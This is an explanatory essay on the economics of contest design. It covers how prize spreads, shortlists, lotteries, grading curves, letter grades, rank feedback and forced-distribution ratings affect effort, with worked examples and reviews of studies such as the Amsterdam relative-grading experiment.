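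Rational contestants wouldn't behave this way, because anyone can make no effort and lose nothing. On average, they won't put in more effort than the prizes are worth, so total effort can't grow without limit. The 2026 paper also notes that earlier shortlisting models, including this one, often can't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The 32% figure is therefore not a sound guide to how many people to admit, while the case for two finalists is stronger when the organizer announces the cut-off.

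Even that case assumes that the organizer can judge ability beforehand. Liu and colleagues simulated contests in which noise made up 40% of the weight in the organizer's assessment. Two finalists still beat an open contest under all three distributions of ability they tried. They did not add luck to the contestants' performances, and such luck could favour a longer shortlist, as in the invention contests discussed earlier.

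## How should prizes or grades be spread across the ranks?

An organizer can give all the prize money to the winner, split it equally among several top contestants, or pay a little less at each step down the ranking. Contestants respond to the gaps between successive prizes, because extra effort earns them more only if it moves them up to a rank with a larger prize.

Write vᵣ for the prize at rank r, and Bᵣ for how much one more unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of finishing in the top r. Identical contestants then work until

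C′(e) = B₁(v₁ − v₂) + B₂(v₂ − v₃) + … + Bₙ₋₁(vₙ₋₁ − vₙ)

Widening a gap between prizes costs more the further down the ranking it is. With prizes of $50, $30, $20 and nothing, the organizer can widen the first gap by $1 by paying the winner $1 more. To widen only the last gap by $1, she has to pay each of the top three $1 more. She therefore compares gaps by Bᵣ/r, the incentive that a dollar buys at gap r.

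The incentive from each gap also depends on a different part of the noise distribution. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) compares two kinds of noise between −1 and 1. One has a triangular density that peaks at zero, and the other has a V-shaped density that peaks at the two ends. In a very large contest, the incentive is the density of noise at the cutoff for a prize. If half the contestants win, that density is 1 for the triangle and 0 for the V. If only the top 2% win, it is 0.2 for the triangle and 0.98 for the V. The V-shaped noise has three times the variance, yet it produces more effort in any winner-take-all contest with at least four contestants.

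### How many equal prizes?

If the organizer knows the noise and the contestants are risk neutral, she should put her whole budget into the gap with the highest Bᵣ/r. That means r equal prizes and nothing for anyone else, as Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, show. The best r depends on the hazard rate h, because

Bᵣ/r = (1/n) × the average of h at the (r + 1)-th best draw

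If the hazard rate rises with luck, one prize is best. If it falls, everyone except the last should get the same prize. If luck is exponentially distributed, the hazard rate is constant, and any division works equally well as long as the last contestant gets nothing. If the hazard rate rises and then falls, several prizes are best in a large enough contest, and the best number of prizes grows with the number of contestants.

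The table gives each contestant's effort when ten people compete for prizes totalling 1 and effort e costs e²/2. The normal, exponential and heavy-tailed distributions are those used earlier for single-prize contests. The remaining column uses noise with density 2x/(1 + x²)² for x above zero, whose hazard rate rises and then falls.

| Equal prizes | Normal | Exponential | Rising, then falling hazard | Heavy-tailed |
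|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.074 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| 9 | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.091 |

Splitting one prize into nine equal prizes cuts effort by almost nine-tenths when noise is normally distributed, but multiplies it by five when noise is heavy-tailed. It also changes the earlier advice to admit only two contestants when noise is heavy-tailed, because two contestants produce a total effort of 0.67, while ten competing for nine equal prizes produce 0.91.

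Drugov and Ryvkin also prove that if noise is symmetric, the best number of winners is less than half the field. Singling out a few people at the bottom can therefore be the best scheme only when the noise is asymmetric.

Drugov and Ryvkin find some support for sharing prizes in a field experiment by Lim, Ahearne and Ham, published in 2009, with groups of 15 professional salespeople. A prize of $60 for each of the top five produced over 50% more sales than a single prize of $300. Drugov and Ryvkin infer that luck in sales was heavy-tailed. That is possible, but salespeople also differ in ability, and many who had no hope of coming first may have had a fair chance of finishing in the top five. In a second experiment, five prizes of $40 did about as well as six prizes falling from $70 to $7.

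### Contests without luck

All-pay auctions give an organizer a different reason to share the prizes more evenly. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) study identical contestants for whom each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. They find that more unequal prizes always discourage effort, and suggest that softer grading curves could both reduce inequality and increase output.

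In one example, three contestants compete for prizes worth 1 in total, and effort e costs each of them e²/2. Contestants again choose their effort at random and break even on average, so their total effort cost averages 1 however the organizer divides the money. With one prize, effort ranges from 0 to 1.41 and averages 0.71. With two equal prizes, it ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.79. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so the same total cost produces more effort when effort varies less. If every unit cost the same, both schemes would produce the same average effort.

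Moldovanu and Sela reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2001. In their model, contestants differ in ability and each knows only their own. As Drugov and Ryvkin summarize the result, a single prize is best if the marginal cost of effort is constant or falling, whatever the distribution of ability. If marginal cost rises, several prizes may be better.

A second prize leads weaker contestants to try harder but the ablest to try less. Suppose three contestants have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each person finds every unit of effort equally hard. When the organizer splits one prize into two equal ones, someone with an ability of 0.3 raises her effort from 0.018 to 0.036, but someone with an ability of 1 cuts hers from 0.67 to 0.17. A second prize can raise average effort only if the ablest find their last units of effort very hard. In this example, if the total burden of effort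 e is proportional to eᵏ, k must be above 3.

The next table gives average effort for three contestants under each set of assumptions, always with a cost of e²/2.

| Assumptions | One prize of 1 | Two prizes of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ability, normal luck | 0.282 | 0.141 |
| Equal ability, heavy-tailed luck | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Equal ability, no luck | 0.707 | 0.785 |
| Private ability, no luck | 0.462 | 0.369 |

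These models disagree because they describe different contests, and an organizer may not know which one she is running. An accurate exam for students of very similar ability is closest to the contest in the third row. If the students differ in ability and don't know how good their classmates are, the fourth row is a better guide, and it favours the single prize.

### Prizes for an organizer who doesn't know the noise

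An employer who has just changed how her staff work may not know what kind of luck, or noise, affects their results. *Robust Tournaments* looks for the prizes that maximize the lowest effort she could get. It assumes she knows only an upper limit on the noise's Shannon entropy, which measures how thinly a distribution spreads its probability. Without such a limit, the noise could be spread so widely that no prizes would have much effect.

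In a very large contest, let w(z) be the prize for someone who outperforms a share z of the others, and let the average prize be 1. Any increase in the prize at z also goes to everyone above z, who make up a share 1 − z of the field. The part of the budget that pays for the increase at z is therefore

γ(z) = (1 − z)w′(z)

These parts add up to 1. Each contestant works until

C′(e) = ∫ h(z)γ(z) dz

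where h(z) is the hazard rate of noise at the same point in the ranking. The worst noise for the organizer has a low hazard rate wherever she spends a lot, so that h(z)γ(z) is the same everywhere. The incentive she can count on then depends on the average of log γ(z), which is highest when γ(z) is 1 throughout. If she instead set it at 1.5 in the upper half of the ranking and 0.5 in the lower half, the guaranteed incentive would fall by 13%. Setting (1 − z)w′(z) equal to 1 gives

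w(z) = −log(1 − z)

Under this formula, the median contestant gets 0.69 times the average prize, someone at the 90th percentile 2.3 times and someone at the 99th 4.6 times. The top tenth receive about a third of the money. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one person out of many takes everything, is 0.5. The worst noise for these prizes is exponential. The formula stays the same if the organizer knows only a limit on how far average luck exceeds the worst possible luck.

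In a small contest, finding the exact prizes takes a numerical calculation. Everyone except the last gets something, and the first prize is always larger than the second. With three contestants, the prizes are about 91%, 9% and 0% of the total, and with four they are 80%, 10%, 10% and 0%. With ten, first place gets 43.4%, second to fourth get 12.4% each, fifth gets 6.9%, sixth and seventh get 4.6% each, eighth gets 2.1%, ninth gets 1.1% and last gets nothing. Some neighbouring ranks get the same prize because a gap between them would create incentives over much of the same range of luck as the gaps above and below already do.

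For large contests there is a simpler rule, which is to spend the same amount on every gap. The prize for rank r is then

vᵣ = (1/(n − 1)) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1))

With ten contestants this gives the winner 31% instead of 43%, so it is only a rough guide at that size.

Winner-take-all offers a much weaker guarantee. If the cost of effort is quadratic, the lowest effort it could produce is at most 7.2% below the robust guarantee with three contestants, 35.5% below with four and 98.9% below with ten. These figures compare the schemes, each under the noise that is worst for it. For winner-take-all with ten contestants, the worst noise behaves like a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then raised to the ninth power. Half of all draws are below 0.2% of the maximum, a pattern few employers are likely to face.

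The distributions in the table for ten contestants are more realistic. With the robust prizes, effort is 0.088 under normal noise, 0.100 under exponential noise, 0.079 when the hazard rate rises and then falls, and 0.050 under heavy-tailed noise. Compared with winner-take-all, the robust prizes reduce effort by 43% if noise is normal but nearly triple it if noise is heavy-tailed. An employer with several years of results could estimate the noise and choose better prizes. The robust prizes make most sense for a new contest, or for one whose results no longer resemble past ones.

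### When a lottery beats a ranking

Some research funders leave part of the decision to chance. For one class of grants, the British Academy draws lots among proposals that meet a quality threshold, and the Swiss National Science Foundation may do so when several proposals are exactly at its funding line. Funders usually justify this by saying that reviewers can't separate proposals of similar quality. But Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, argues that a lottery can also raise total effort, and that the case for it is stronger when judges are accurate.

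Suppose a very large number of identical applicants compete for prizes worth 1 each, with enough prizes for a fifth of them, and an effort of e costs e²/2. If the funder sees effort perfectly and rewards the best, applicants outdo each other until their effort costs as much as the prize is worth. A fifth of them choose an effort of 1.41 and the rest make none, so average effort is 0.28. Suppose the funder instead sets a minimum standard of 0.63 and draws lots among everyone who meets it. Meeting the standard costs 0.2, which is what a one-in-five chance of a prize is worth, so everyone is willing to do it. Average effort more than doubles, to 0.63, while the total cost of effort stays the same.

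The standard is essential because a lottery open to everyone would give nobody a reason to work. By contrast, the proposal to pool the lowest scores in Turkey's university entrance exam aimed to reduce preparation.

When luck affects performance, contestants have less reason to give up, and if luck matters enough, a lottery only weakens their incentive. In Valvassori Bolgè's model with noise, luck multiplies effort, and its logarithm is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With the same prizes and costs, the lottery is better than a plain ranking only when σ is below about 0.70, the level at which one standard deviation of good luck doubles a contestant's measured performance. If σ is 0.35, the funder should set a standard that about 56% of applicants will meet and give each of them about a 36% chance of a prize.

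This argument suits a teacher better than a research funder. A teacher wants every student to learn, but a funder may get little from the work that goes into rejected proposals. If the funder values only the effort of the applicants who win funding, a ranking is better in the example with perfect judging, because the winners' effort is 1.41 instead of 0.63. The applicants in the example are also identical. If they differ in ability, a lottery will sometimes pass over the best proposal.

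### Letter grades or exact marks?

Letter grades also treat people with different results alike. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, find that if students care mainly about their rank in class, letter grades often make them work harder than exact marks do. In their model, a student cares about how many classmates get a higher or lower grade than she does.

In a small example, a strong student scores between 70 and 80 if she doesn't study and between 80 and 90 if she does. A weak student scores between 50 and 60 if he doesn't study and between 60 and 70 if he does. All scores within a range are equally likely. Each student gains 1 from outranking the other, loses 1 from being outranked and gets nothing from a tie. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student comes first whether or not either of them studies, so neither has a reason to study.

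Now suppose the teacher gives an A for 85 or more, a B for 60 or more and a C for anything lower. If both students study, the weak one gets a B, while the strong one gets an A half the time and a B otherwise. On average, the strong student gets 0.5 and the weak one gets −0.5. If only the strong student stopped studying, the two would always tie and the strong student would get 0. If only the weak student stopped, that student would get a C and −1. Studying therefore gains each of them 0.5, so both will study if they mind the effort by less than that.

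If the teacher lowered the cutoff for an A to 80, the strong student could be sure of one by studying. The weak student, unable to match her, would stop working. The strong student would then stop too, because a B would be enough to outrank the weak student's C. *Grading Exams* shows more generally that when abilities differ widely, the best absolute scheme always uses coarse grades and awards fewer A's than there are top-quality students.

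The same work proves that absolute grading is better than a curve if students' scores are independent. In the example, a curve with one A and one B would always give the A to the strong student, so neither would study. But that assumption rules out shocks that affect everyone's score. If the exam turned out to be ten points harder, the strong student would get a B whether or not she had studied, so the fixed cutoffs would no longer reward her for studying.

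The case for coarse grades is weaker when students are equally able. Suppose a student's status is the number of classmates below her minus the number above her. In a class of three with normally distributed luck, one more unit of effort raises her expected status by 1.13 if the teacher ranks everyone and by 0.85 if the teacher names only the best student. With heavy-tailed luck, it raises her expected status by 1.33 under a full ranking and by 1.50 if the teacher names only the worst student. Drugov and Ryvkin prove more generally that a full ranking is best for distributions of luck such as the normal, but that when the hazard rate is falling, it is best to put everyone except the last student in the top category.

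Harvard's new rules combine a cap on A's with percentile ranks for honours. The cap makes A's scarce, which in theory is the right design for a class of mixed ability, but the percentile ranks can come close to a full ranking.

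## Do students work harder when they are graded or ranked against each other?

A student has the most to gain from studying when she expects to finish close to a cutoff. In *The learning effect of assessment and evaluation in high school*, Becker and Rosen (1992) extended Lazear and Rosen's tournament model to students, so that effort depends on a student's place in the distribution of attainment. In such a model, a single pass mark can leave both the weakest and the strongest students idle.

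Suppose luck on an exam has a standard deviation of ten points and students' expected scores range from 40 to 80. The table shows what a student gains by studying enough to add one point to her expected score, as a percentage of the value of passing. In the last column, the teacher replaces the pass mark with cutoffs at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, each worth a fifth as much as passing.

| Expected score | Pass mark of 60 | Pass mark of 80 | Five cutoffs |
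|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

With a pass mark of 60, a student who expects 80 will almost certainly pass and one who expects 40 will almost certainly fail, so neither gains much from working harder. A pass mark of 80 motivates only the best students. Five cutoffs spread the incentive more evenly, but they weaken it for students in the middle.

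A curve that passes half the class keeps the cutoff in the middle of the class however hard the exam is. If the exam is 20 points harder than the teacher intended, a fixed pass mark of 60 works like one of 80. Students rarely know the difficulty beforehand. Under a fixed mark, one more point raises the average student's chance of passing by 4.0 percentage points if difficulty doesn't vary, but by only 1.8 if it varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a large class on a curve, the increase is 4.0 percentage points in both cases.

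Grading on a curve does little to motivate students who are far from the middle, and in a small class each student's grade also depends on classmates' luck. When two equally able students compete for one pass, an extra point raises a student's chance of passing by only 2.8%. Landeras (2009), in *Student effort*, proves that a curve draws more effort than a fixed standard when luck mostly affects everyone alike, and less when luck is mostly individual.

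Landeras also shows that more luck doesn't always discourage effort under a fixed standard. If the standard deviation of luck doubles to 20 points, the student who expects 80 against a pass mark of 60 is less certain to pass. One more point now raises her chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points, up from 0.5. For the student who expects 60, the gain from one more point halves.

### Four summer classes

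*Does Rank-Order Grading Improve Student Performance?* (Cherry and Ellis, 2005) compared grading on a curve with grading on a fixed scale in four sections of an introductory macroeconomics course at Appalachian State University in 2002. The 113 students had the same instructor, material and multiple-choice exams. In each of two summer sessions, one section was graded on a fixed scale, with an A for scores of at least 93%, and the other on a curve, with an A for outperforming 90% of the class. The curve applied to the earlier class in one session and the later class in the other, so the time of day can't explain any difference between the two systems.

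Students graded on the curve scored about three percentage points higher than those on a fixed scale, or a fifth of a standard deviation, after adjustments for previous grades, attendance and other characteristics. Most of the gain came from the stronger students. Cherry and Ellis think this is because a fixed scale has "dead ranges" in which more work can't change the grade, so a student who is sure of 93% can stop working. A student far ahead of her class on a curve could stop too, but she may not know how far ahead she is.

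The study's main weakness is that it covered only four classes. If one of the curved classes happened to be keener than the others, that difference would look like an effect of the curve. The adjustment for attendance is also questionable, because going to class is itself a form of effort. Each extra day of attendance was associated with 3.3 more points on the exams, so even a small effect of grading on attendance would distort the estimate.

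The two systems also differed in strictness. If scores were roughly normal, about one student in eight would have failed on the fixed scale, compared with one in 20 on the curve. Weak students had less reason to fear failing on the curve, which may be why they improved so little.

Paredes (2017), in *Grading System and Student Effort*, models a switch from absolute to relative grading and predicts that, when outcomes involve little uncertainty, less able students will work harder and more able ones will work less. This may be because a strong student graded on a curve only has to stay ahead of her classmates rather than reach a fixed standard. The distribution of effort did change among Chilean university students who went through such a switch. If Paredes is right, comparing average effort could miss most of the effect of grading on a curve.

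In an experiment in Marinakis's dissertation, *Tournaments and Piece Rates under Limited Liability, Liquidity Constraints and Peer Effects*, relative evaluation reduced students' effort, although it also discouraged them from sharing answers. Stronger incentives reduced effort as well. Nearly any economic model predicts that stronger incentives will increase effort, so something other than the grading scheme may have been driving these students.

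### The Amsterdam experiment

The best direct test is *Does Relative Grading Help Male Students?* (Czibor, Onderstal and colleagues, 2014). It avoids the problem of comparing whole classes by randomly dividing the 529 students on a second-year economics course at the University of Amsterdam into two groups. Both groups took the same two exams, each worth half of the course grade. One group had the midterm graded on a curve and the final graded against a fixed standard, and the other group had the reverse. The main comparison uses the midterm, which students took before seeing any exam results.

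The researchers recorded attendance at lectures and tutorials, homework, and the hours students said they spent studying. Most of these hardly differed between the groups. Men on the curve reported spending more time on homework but didn't get better marks for it, while women on the curve got slightly better homework marks without reporting more time.

On the midterm, students graded on the curve averaged 19.4 correct answers out of 30, and the others averaged 19.2. The standard deviation was 3.8, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of half a question to a gain of 0.85. Cherry and Ellis's gain of a fifth of a standard deviation would be about 0.8 questions here, just inside that range. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and a large effect in Amsterdam is unlikely.

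Grading on a curve may have affected who took the exam. Sixteen students graded on the curve missed the exam, compared with 30 under the fixed standard. If the extra students who came were weak, they would have lowered the curved group's average a little and hidden part of any benefit.

In 2014, Czibor and colleagues emphasized a result for the 126 students on the English-language programme, whom they considered more motivated. Men in this group scored 1.5 to 2.2 questions higher when graded on a curve, while women did no better. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out students who had misunderstood the grading rules. In an undated abstract, Onderstal, Czibor and colleagues instead report that only "marginal students" responded. By 2016, Czibor and colleagues reported no effect on preparation or scores for either gender. *Does relative grading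 help male students?*, the article published in 2020, also reported no effect among students who scored high on measures of competitiveness.

The published conclusion is safer, because researchers who check enough subgroups will usually find one that seems to respond, and an effect in a few dozen men could easily arise by chance. Czibor and colleagues think the curve failed because their students cared little about excellence. The Dutch have a word, *zesjescultuur*, for being content with a six out of ten, the lowest passing grade.

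### How much effort is there in an exam score?

A score reflects what a student already knew, how much she studied, how hard she concentrated during the exam, and luck. Luck matters most when students are alike. *The Impact of Grading on a Curve* (Bailey and Steed, 2012) describes simulations by Kulick and Wright in which each of 400 students had her own chance of answering any question correctly. The correlation between that chance and the exam score was 0.81 when the chances ranged from 50% to 100%, but practically zero when they ranged only from 74% to 76%.

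Bailey and Steed then looked at 1,685 real students in a first-year critical thinking course. Correlations between their scores on the four main exams ranged from 0.46 to 0.59. With a correlation of 0.5, students who score ten points above average on one exam will score about five above average on the next, even if they work just as hard.

Part of the evidence that Czibor and colleagues gave in 2014 for a culture of just passing came from 148 students whose midterm and homework results guaranteed them a pass if they turned up for the final. These students' average fell from 23.4 correct answers on the midterm to 19.2 on the final, while the other students' average fell by only about one.

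But some of the 148 were in the group because they had been lucky on the midterm. The average for the whole course fell from 19.3 to 17.4. If scores on the two exams had a correlation of 0.5, students who were 4.1 points above average on the midterm would be about 2 points above average on the final, or at 19.4, which is almost exactly what the 148 averaged. The whole course may have worked less for the final, or the final may have been harder, but these figures don't show that students who were sure of passing slacked off more than the rest.

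In a randomized experiment, luck affects both groups equally, so it makes small effects hard to detect but doesn't bias the comparison between grading systems. Interpreting an effect is harder. Czibor and colleagues at first believed that some men did better when graded on a curve, and they attributed this to concentration during the exam because those men had hardly prepared more. Better concentration during an exam would be of little use to a teacher who wants students to learn the subject. Effort can also rise without improving scores, as it did in Brownback's quizzes.

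### Competing for money

Some researchers have added cash contests to ordinary courses, which lets them vary the prizes more freely than grades. In *Incentives versus Sorting in Tournaments*, students in an introductory microeconomics course chose among contests with different prizes for the best final exam. The experimental comparison showed no effect of taking part on study effort or exam results. A simple comparison of the contests had suggested that prizes improved results, as earlier studies had found, but this was apparently because large prizes attracted stronger students, much as they attract faster runners to road races.

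De Paola and co-authors avoided this problem by randomly assigning students to contests with different prize spreads. Contrary to Lazear and Rosen's model, larger spreads did not improve performance, and they lowered it among students who disliked risk. Nerves could explain this, as Orszag suggested for golfers, but that explanation is no easier to test here.

*Strategic Interactions and Peer Learning in Contests* (Ozer, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that recorded effort directly. In autumn 2024, students aged 15 and 16 at ten Turkish high schools had ten days to prepare for a maths exam, using a website that logged their activity. Some earned 20 lira for each correct answer. Others competed in groups of ten for three prizes of 500 lira, or in groups of two for a single prize of 500. Some studied alone and others with an assigned partner. In the two-person contests, the partner was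 also the only rival.

| Reward | Days logged in, studying alone | Days logged in, with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| Three prizes among ten | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| One prize between two | 1.67 | 1.27 |

The two-person contest seems to have encouraged students to study alone, but more than half of all students never logged in, and the differences between studying alone and with a partner were not statistically significant. The difference was clearer on the exam, where students with a partner in the two-person contests scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower than those who studied alone. These partners also exchanged the fewest messages.

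The fall in cooperation is easy to explain, because if students are equally able and luck is normally distributed, a point gained by the partner reduces a student's chance of a prize about eight times as much in the contest between two as in the contest among ten. The extra solitary study is harder to explain, because a point the student gains herself improves her chance slightly more in the larger contest. Perhaps more students took part in the contest between two because it gave them a one-in-two chance of a prize instead of three in ten.

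### Homework in schools that rank

Ozer's contests lasted ten days, but many American high schools reward class rank for years. Rosenzweig and Xu (2023), in *Class Peers as Competitors and Educators*, study what happens when the mix of students in a school changes. They combine records of where the government settled refugees with a national survey of students in their final year in 1992, which covered homework hours and test scores.

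When stronger students joined a year group, the strong students already there did less homework, and students helped each other less. Both effects were larger in schools that gave more weight to rank when awarding honours. Stronger classmates raised test scores in schools that put little emphasis on rank, presumably because students learned from them, but this benefit disappeared in the most competitive schools. Weaker students, who had little chance of an award, hardly reacted.

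These findings show how ranking changes the effect of strong classmates, but not that students in schools that rank work less overall than they would without ranking. In a May 2026 revision, Rosenzweig and Xu cite Fang and colleagues as proving that any reward for relative standing reduces effort. But the proof only compares more and less unequal prizes in a contest without luck. With no reward at all, nobody in that model would work.

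### Do men respond more than women?

Czibor and colleagues expected men to benefit from the curve because earlier experiments had found that men respond more to competition. In the best known, by Uri Gneezy and others in 2003, men solved more mazes when competing than when paid for each maze solved, while women in mixed groups did not. Studies in schools often find a similar difference. Bigoni and colleagues found that competition made male students, but not female ones, work harder on homework that counted for little. Jalava and colleagues tested several non-financial incentives on primary-school children and found that boys improved only under relative grading.

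Entrance exams show a similar gap. In one French study, women did better than men in a national school-leaving exam but worse in the highly competitive admission exam of the business school HEC. The two exams may have tested different skills, so competition is not the only possible explanation. When a reform in Ontario made two year groups compete for university places at the same time, men's performance improved relative to women's.

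In the Amsterdam survey, the men and women were equally confident and equally willing to enter a contest. Women who choose an economics degree may be more competitive than women in general, which would make gender a poor predictor of who responds to a curve. But the published analysis also used direct measures of competitiveness, and those didn't predict a response either. A teacher therefore has little reason to expect a curve to help the men in her class.

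### Avoiding the courses with fewer A's

Universities that limit high grades also give students a reason to take other courses. From 2004, Wellesley, a women's college in Massachusetts, capped the average grade at B+ in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. The cap forced humanities and most social science departments to grade more strictly, while economics and the sciences were already strict. A 2014 study by Kristin Butcher, Patrick McEwan and Akila Weerapana compared the two groups of departments. It found that those that had to lower their grades lost enrolments and majors relative to the others, and their students rated professors lower. Gaps in grades between racial groups also widened.

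Enrolments don't show how hard the remaining students worked. If the least committed students leave a course when its grades fall, average effort in that course will rise even if no student works harder. To compare effort before and after a grade cap, researchers need to follow the same students across all their courses.

In 2004, Princeton set a target that no more than 35% of grades in undergraduate courses be in the A range. The share fell from almost half to a little over 40%. The university dropped the target in 2014, after a faculty committee concluded that people often mistook it for a quota and that it made students feel they were competing for a limited number of A's. The target's effect on how much students studied is unknown, because it applied to every department and so left no unaffected comparison group like Wellesley's science departments.

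A change in the opposite direction confirms that grades influence which courses students take. In autumn 2016, instructors of introductory economics at a large Midwestern university loosened their curve. The share of students getting some kind of A rose from 25% to at least 35%, and the share getting an A or a B rose from 58% to at least 75%. *Ahead of the Curve* (Owen, 2021) compared nearly 12,000 students who had the same rank in their class but received different letter grades.

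A grade one step higher, such as an A− instead of a B+, made a student 2.6 percentage points more likely to take the next economics course. It also made the student one point more likely to major in economics and 2.4 points more likely to major in business, which required the introductory course. Men and women responded about equally. Because Owen compares students with the same class rank, the study can't show whether the looser curve made everyone work less.

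In a 2010 study of course evaluations at the University of California, San Diego, Philip Babcock estimated that students would study about half as much in a class where the average expected grade was an A as in the same course, with the same instructor, where it was a C. Scarcer A's may not explain all of that difference, because expected grades also fall when an instructor sets harder work, which takes longer however many A's are available.

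### Telling people their rank

Grading on a curve rewards students for their rank and usually gives them some information about it. Several studies separate the reward from the information by telling people where they stand while paying or grading them only on their own performance. If people simply enjoy being ahead of others, this information should make them work harder.

In 2010, Ghazala Azmat and Nagore Iriberri reported on a Spanish high school that, for one year, told students how their average grade compared with the class average. Grades rose by 5%, across the whole range of students. They also rose in externally marked exams, so teachers had not just become more generous. The improvement disappeared once the school stopped giving the information.

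Azmat and Iriberri, working with Manuel Bagues and Antonio Cabrales, found the opposite in a later experiment at a university in Madrid, published in 2019. Over three years, the university regularly told a randomly chosen group of students their position in the grade distribution. These students passed fewer exams and got lower grades than students who weren't told, though the two groups had similar grades and graduation rates in the end. Most students had underestimated their rank, and they did worse after learning the truth. Those who had overestimated it did, if anything, better.

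A workplace experiment also found a negative effect of ranking. Iwan Barankay studied 1,754 furniture salespeople who earned commission on their own sales and had always been told their rank. When the company stopped telling a random group their rank, that group's sales rose by 11%. Only men responded to the change. According to Barankay, salespeople who ranked worse than they expected shifted their effort to selling other brands of furniture.

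Good news about rank reduced effort in Madrid, while bad news reduced it among the salespeople. This may be because the salespeople could put their effort elsewhere, whereas a student usually can't swap a required course for one where she ranks higher. But this explanation came after the results were known, and it doesn't account for the Spanish high school unless its students had mostly overestimated themselves.

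Students can also learn about the reward from their rank. In *Information feedback in relative grading*, Kajitani, Morimoto and Suzuki (2020) gave 255 first-year students at a Japanese university their midterm scores and told 125 of them, chosen at random, their rank as well. The course was compulsory and the pass mark was 60, but the instructors could raise everyone's marks if too few students would otherwise pass. They had added nine points the previous semester.

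The students who learned their rank did better on the final exam on average, and the improvement came from those with low midterm scores. A student could not have told from a score of 50 alone whether she was likely to pass, since the adjustment depended on how everyone else did. She could judge this better from her rank, so she had a good reason to react to it even if she had no interest in beating her classmates.

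Laboratory contests that reward rank give conflicting results on how feedback affects people who are behind. Kajitani and colleagues mention two studies in which it lowered their performance and another in which it raised their effort. The theory allows both, depending on how far behind people are, and rank alone doesn't show that distance. Barankay told some salespeople both their rank and the sales they needed to reach the top 10%, 25% and 50%. They sold significantly more than salespeople who were told only their rank, and about as much as those who received no feedback.

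## What happens to effort, help and risk-taking when employers rank their staff?

Jack Welch, who ran General Electric from 1981 to 2001, made its managers name the top 20% and the bottom 10% of their staff every year. This "vitality curve" is the best-known forced distribution. People at the top could expect large bonuses, the middle 70% carried on as before, and people at the bottom might lose their jobs. *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration* (Loberg, Nüesch and Foege, 2021) reports that Ford used shares of 10%, 80% and 10%. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) cites a 1999 estimate that a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used some kind of relative evaluation.

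Microsoft dropped its curve in November 2013, after former employees blamed it for setting colleagues against each other. Yahoo adopted one at about the same time, and the business press predicted that it would go just as badly. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would dismiss its lowest performers, about 5% of its staff, and hire replacements. A single round of dismissals gives employees the same reason to worry about their rank as a forced distribution does.

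The practice is less common outside the United States. *The Complementary Use of Experiments and Field Data to Evaluate Management Practices* (Kampkötter and Sliwka, 2015) reports a survey of German workplaces with at least 50 employees. Among those that appraised their staff in 2012, about 15% gave managers a recommended distribution of ratings as a guideline. Strictly forced distributions were very rare.

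Firms adopt these rules because managers left to themselves give nearly everyone the same grade. At the Dutch aircraft maker Fokker, 81% of white-collar employees got the middle grade of five, and at a large Italian bank 83% got one of the top two. Managers do this partly out of kindness. In a call centre where researchers could also see objective results, employees got better ratings for the same performance if they had worked with their supervisor for longer or belonged to a smaller team.

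If almost everyone gets the same grade, working harder barely affects it. A forced distribution makes effort matter again. In a large department of equally able people, with luck as in the earlier exam examples, one more point of performance raises a worker's chance of a top rating by 2.8 percentage points, the same as for an A limited to the top fifth of a large class. Under Welch's shares, it also lowers her chance of a bottom rating by 1.8 points. Avoiding a bottom rating therefore gives her more reason to work than earning a top one if the harm from the bottom rating is more than 1.6 times the benefit of the top one, as it probably is for someone who might be dismissed.

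The shares make little sense in small teams. If a manager's five subordinates are a random sample of the firm, there is a 41% chance that exactly one of them belongs to its top fifth, a 33% chance that none does, and a 26% chance that more than one does. Many large firms therefore have panels of managers compare 60 or 80 employees at once.

### Does forcing the grades raise output?

Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013), in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, tested the rule in a laboratory. As Kampkötter and Sliwka describe it, each group had one supervisor and three workers, who did a tedious task for eight rounds. The supervisor earned more when the workers produced more, and graded them after each round from 1 (best) to 5. The best grade was worth €10 and the worst nothing, and the researchers paid out one round chosen at random.

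Supervisors who could grade as they liked gave a 1 or a 2 more than 80% of the time and a 4 or a 5 less than 10% of the time. In other groups, the supervisor had to give one worker a 1 or a 2, one a 3 and one a 4 or a 5, and these groups produced about 6% more. The gain was 12% in a version where supervisors paid part of the bonuses. After seeing their grades, workers who found that they could get a high bonus without working harder eased off, which may explain the difference.

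The researchers had matched workers of similar ability, and contests should work best when abilities are similar. The gain was also less clear among people who had first worked under unrestricted grading. This makes the result harder to apply, because a company that introduces a forced distribution will usually have staff who are used to lenient ratings.

Evidence from real workplaces suggests the same but is harder to interpret. Kampkötter and Sliwka studied bonuses at about 40 German banks from 2005 to 2007. When a unit's managers spread bonuses more unequally, bonuses in that unit tended to be higher the next year, which should mean the unit had earned more. Moving from the most equal fifth of units to the most unequal fifth was associated with a rise of over 30% in the next year's bonuses. At the lowest levels of the hierarchy, however, more unequal bonuses were followed by lower ones.

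A gain of 30% seems too large to be an effect of incentives alone. The study measures inequality relative to the average bonus, so a bad year can make a unit look more unequal by lowering the average, and the next year's recovery then looks like a benefit of inequality. Kampkötter and Sliwka tried to avoid such problems by using changes in inequality in other units of the same bank, but a bad year for the whole bank would affect those units too.

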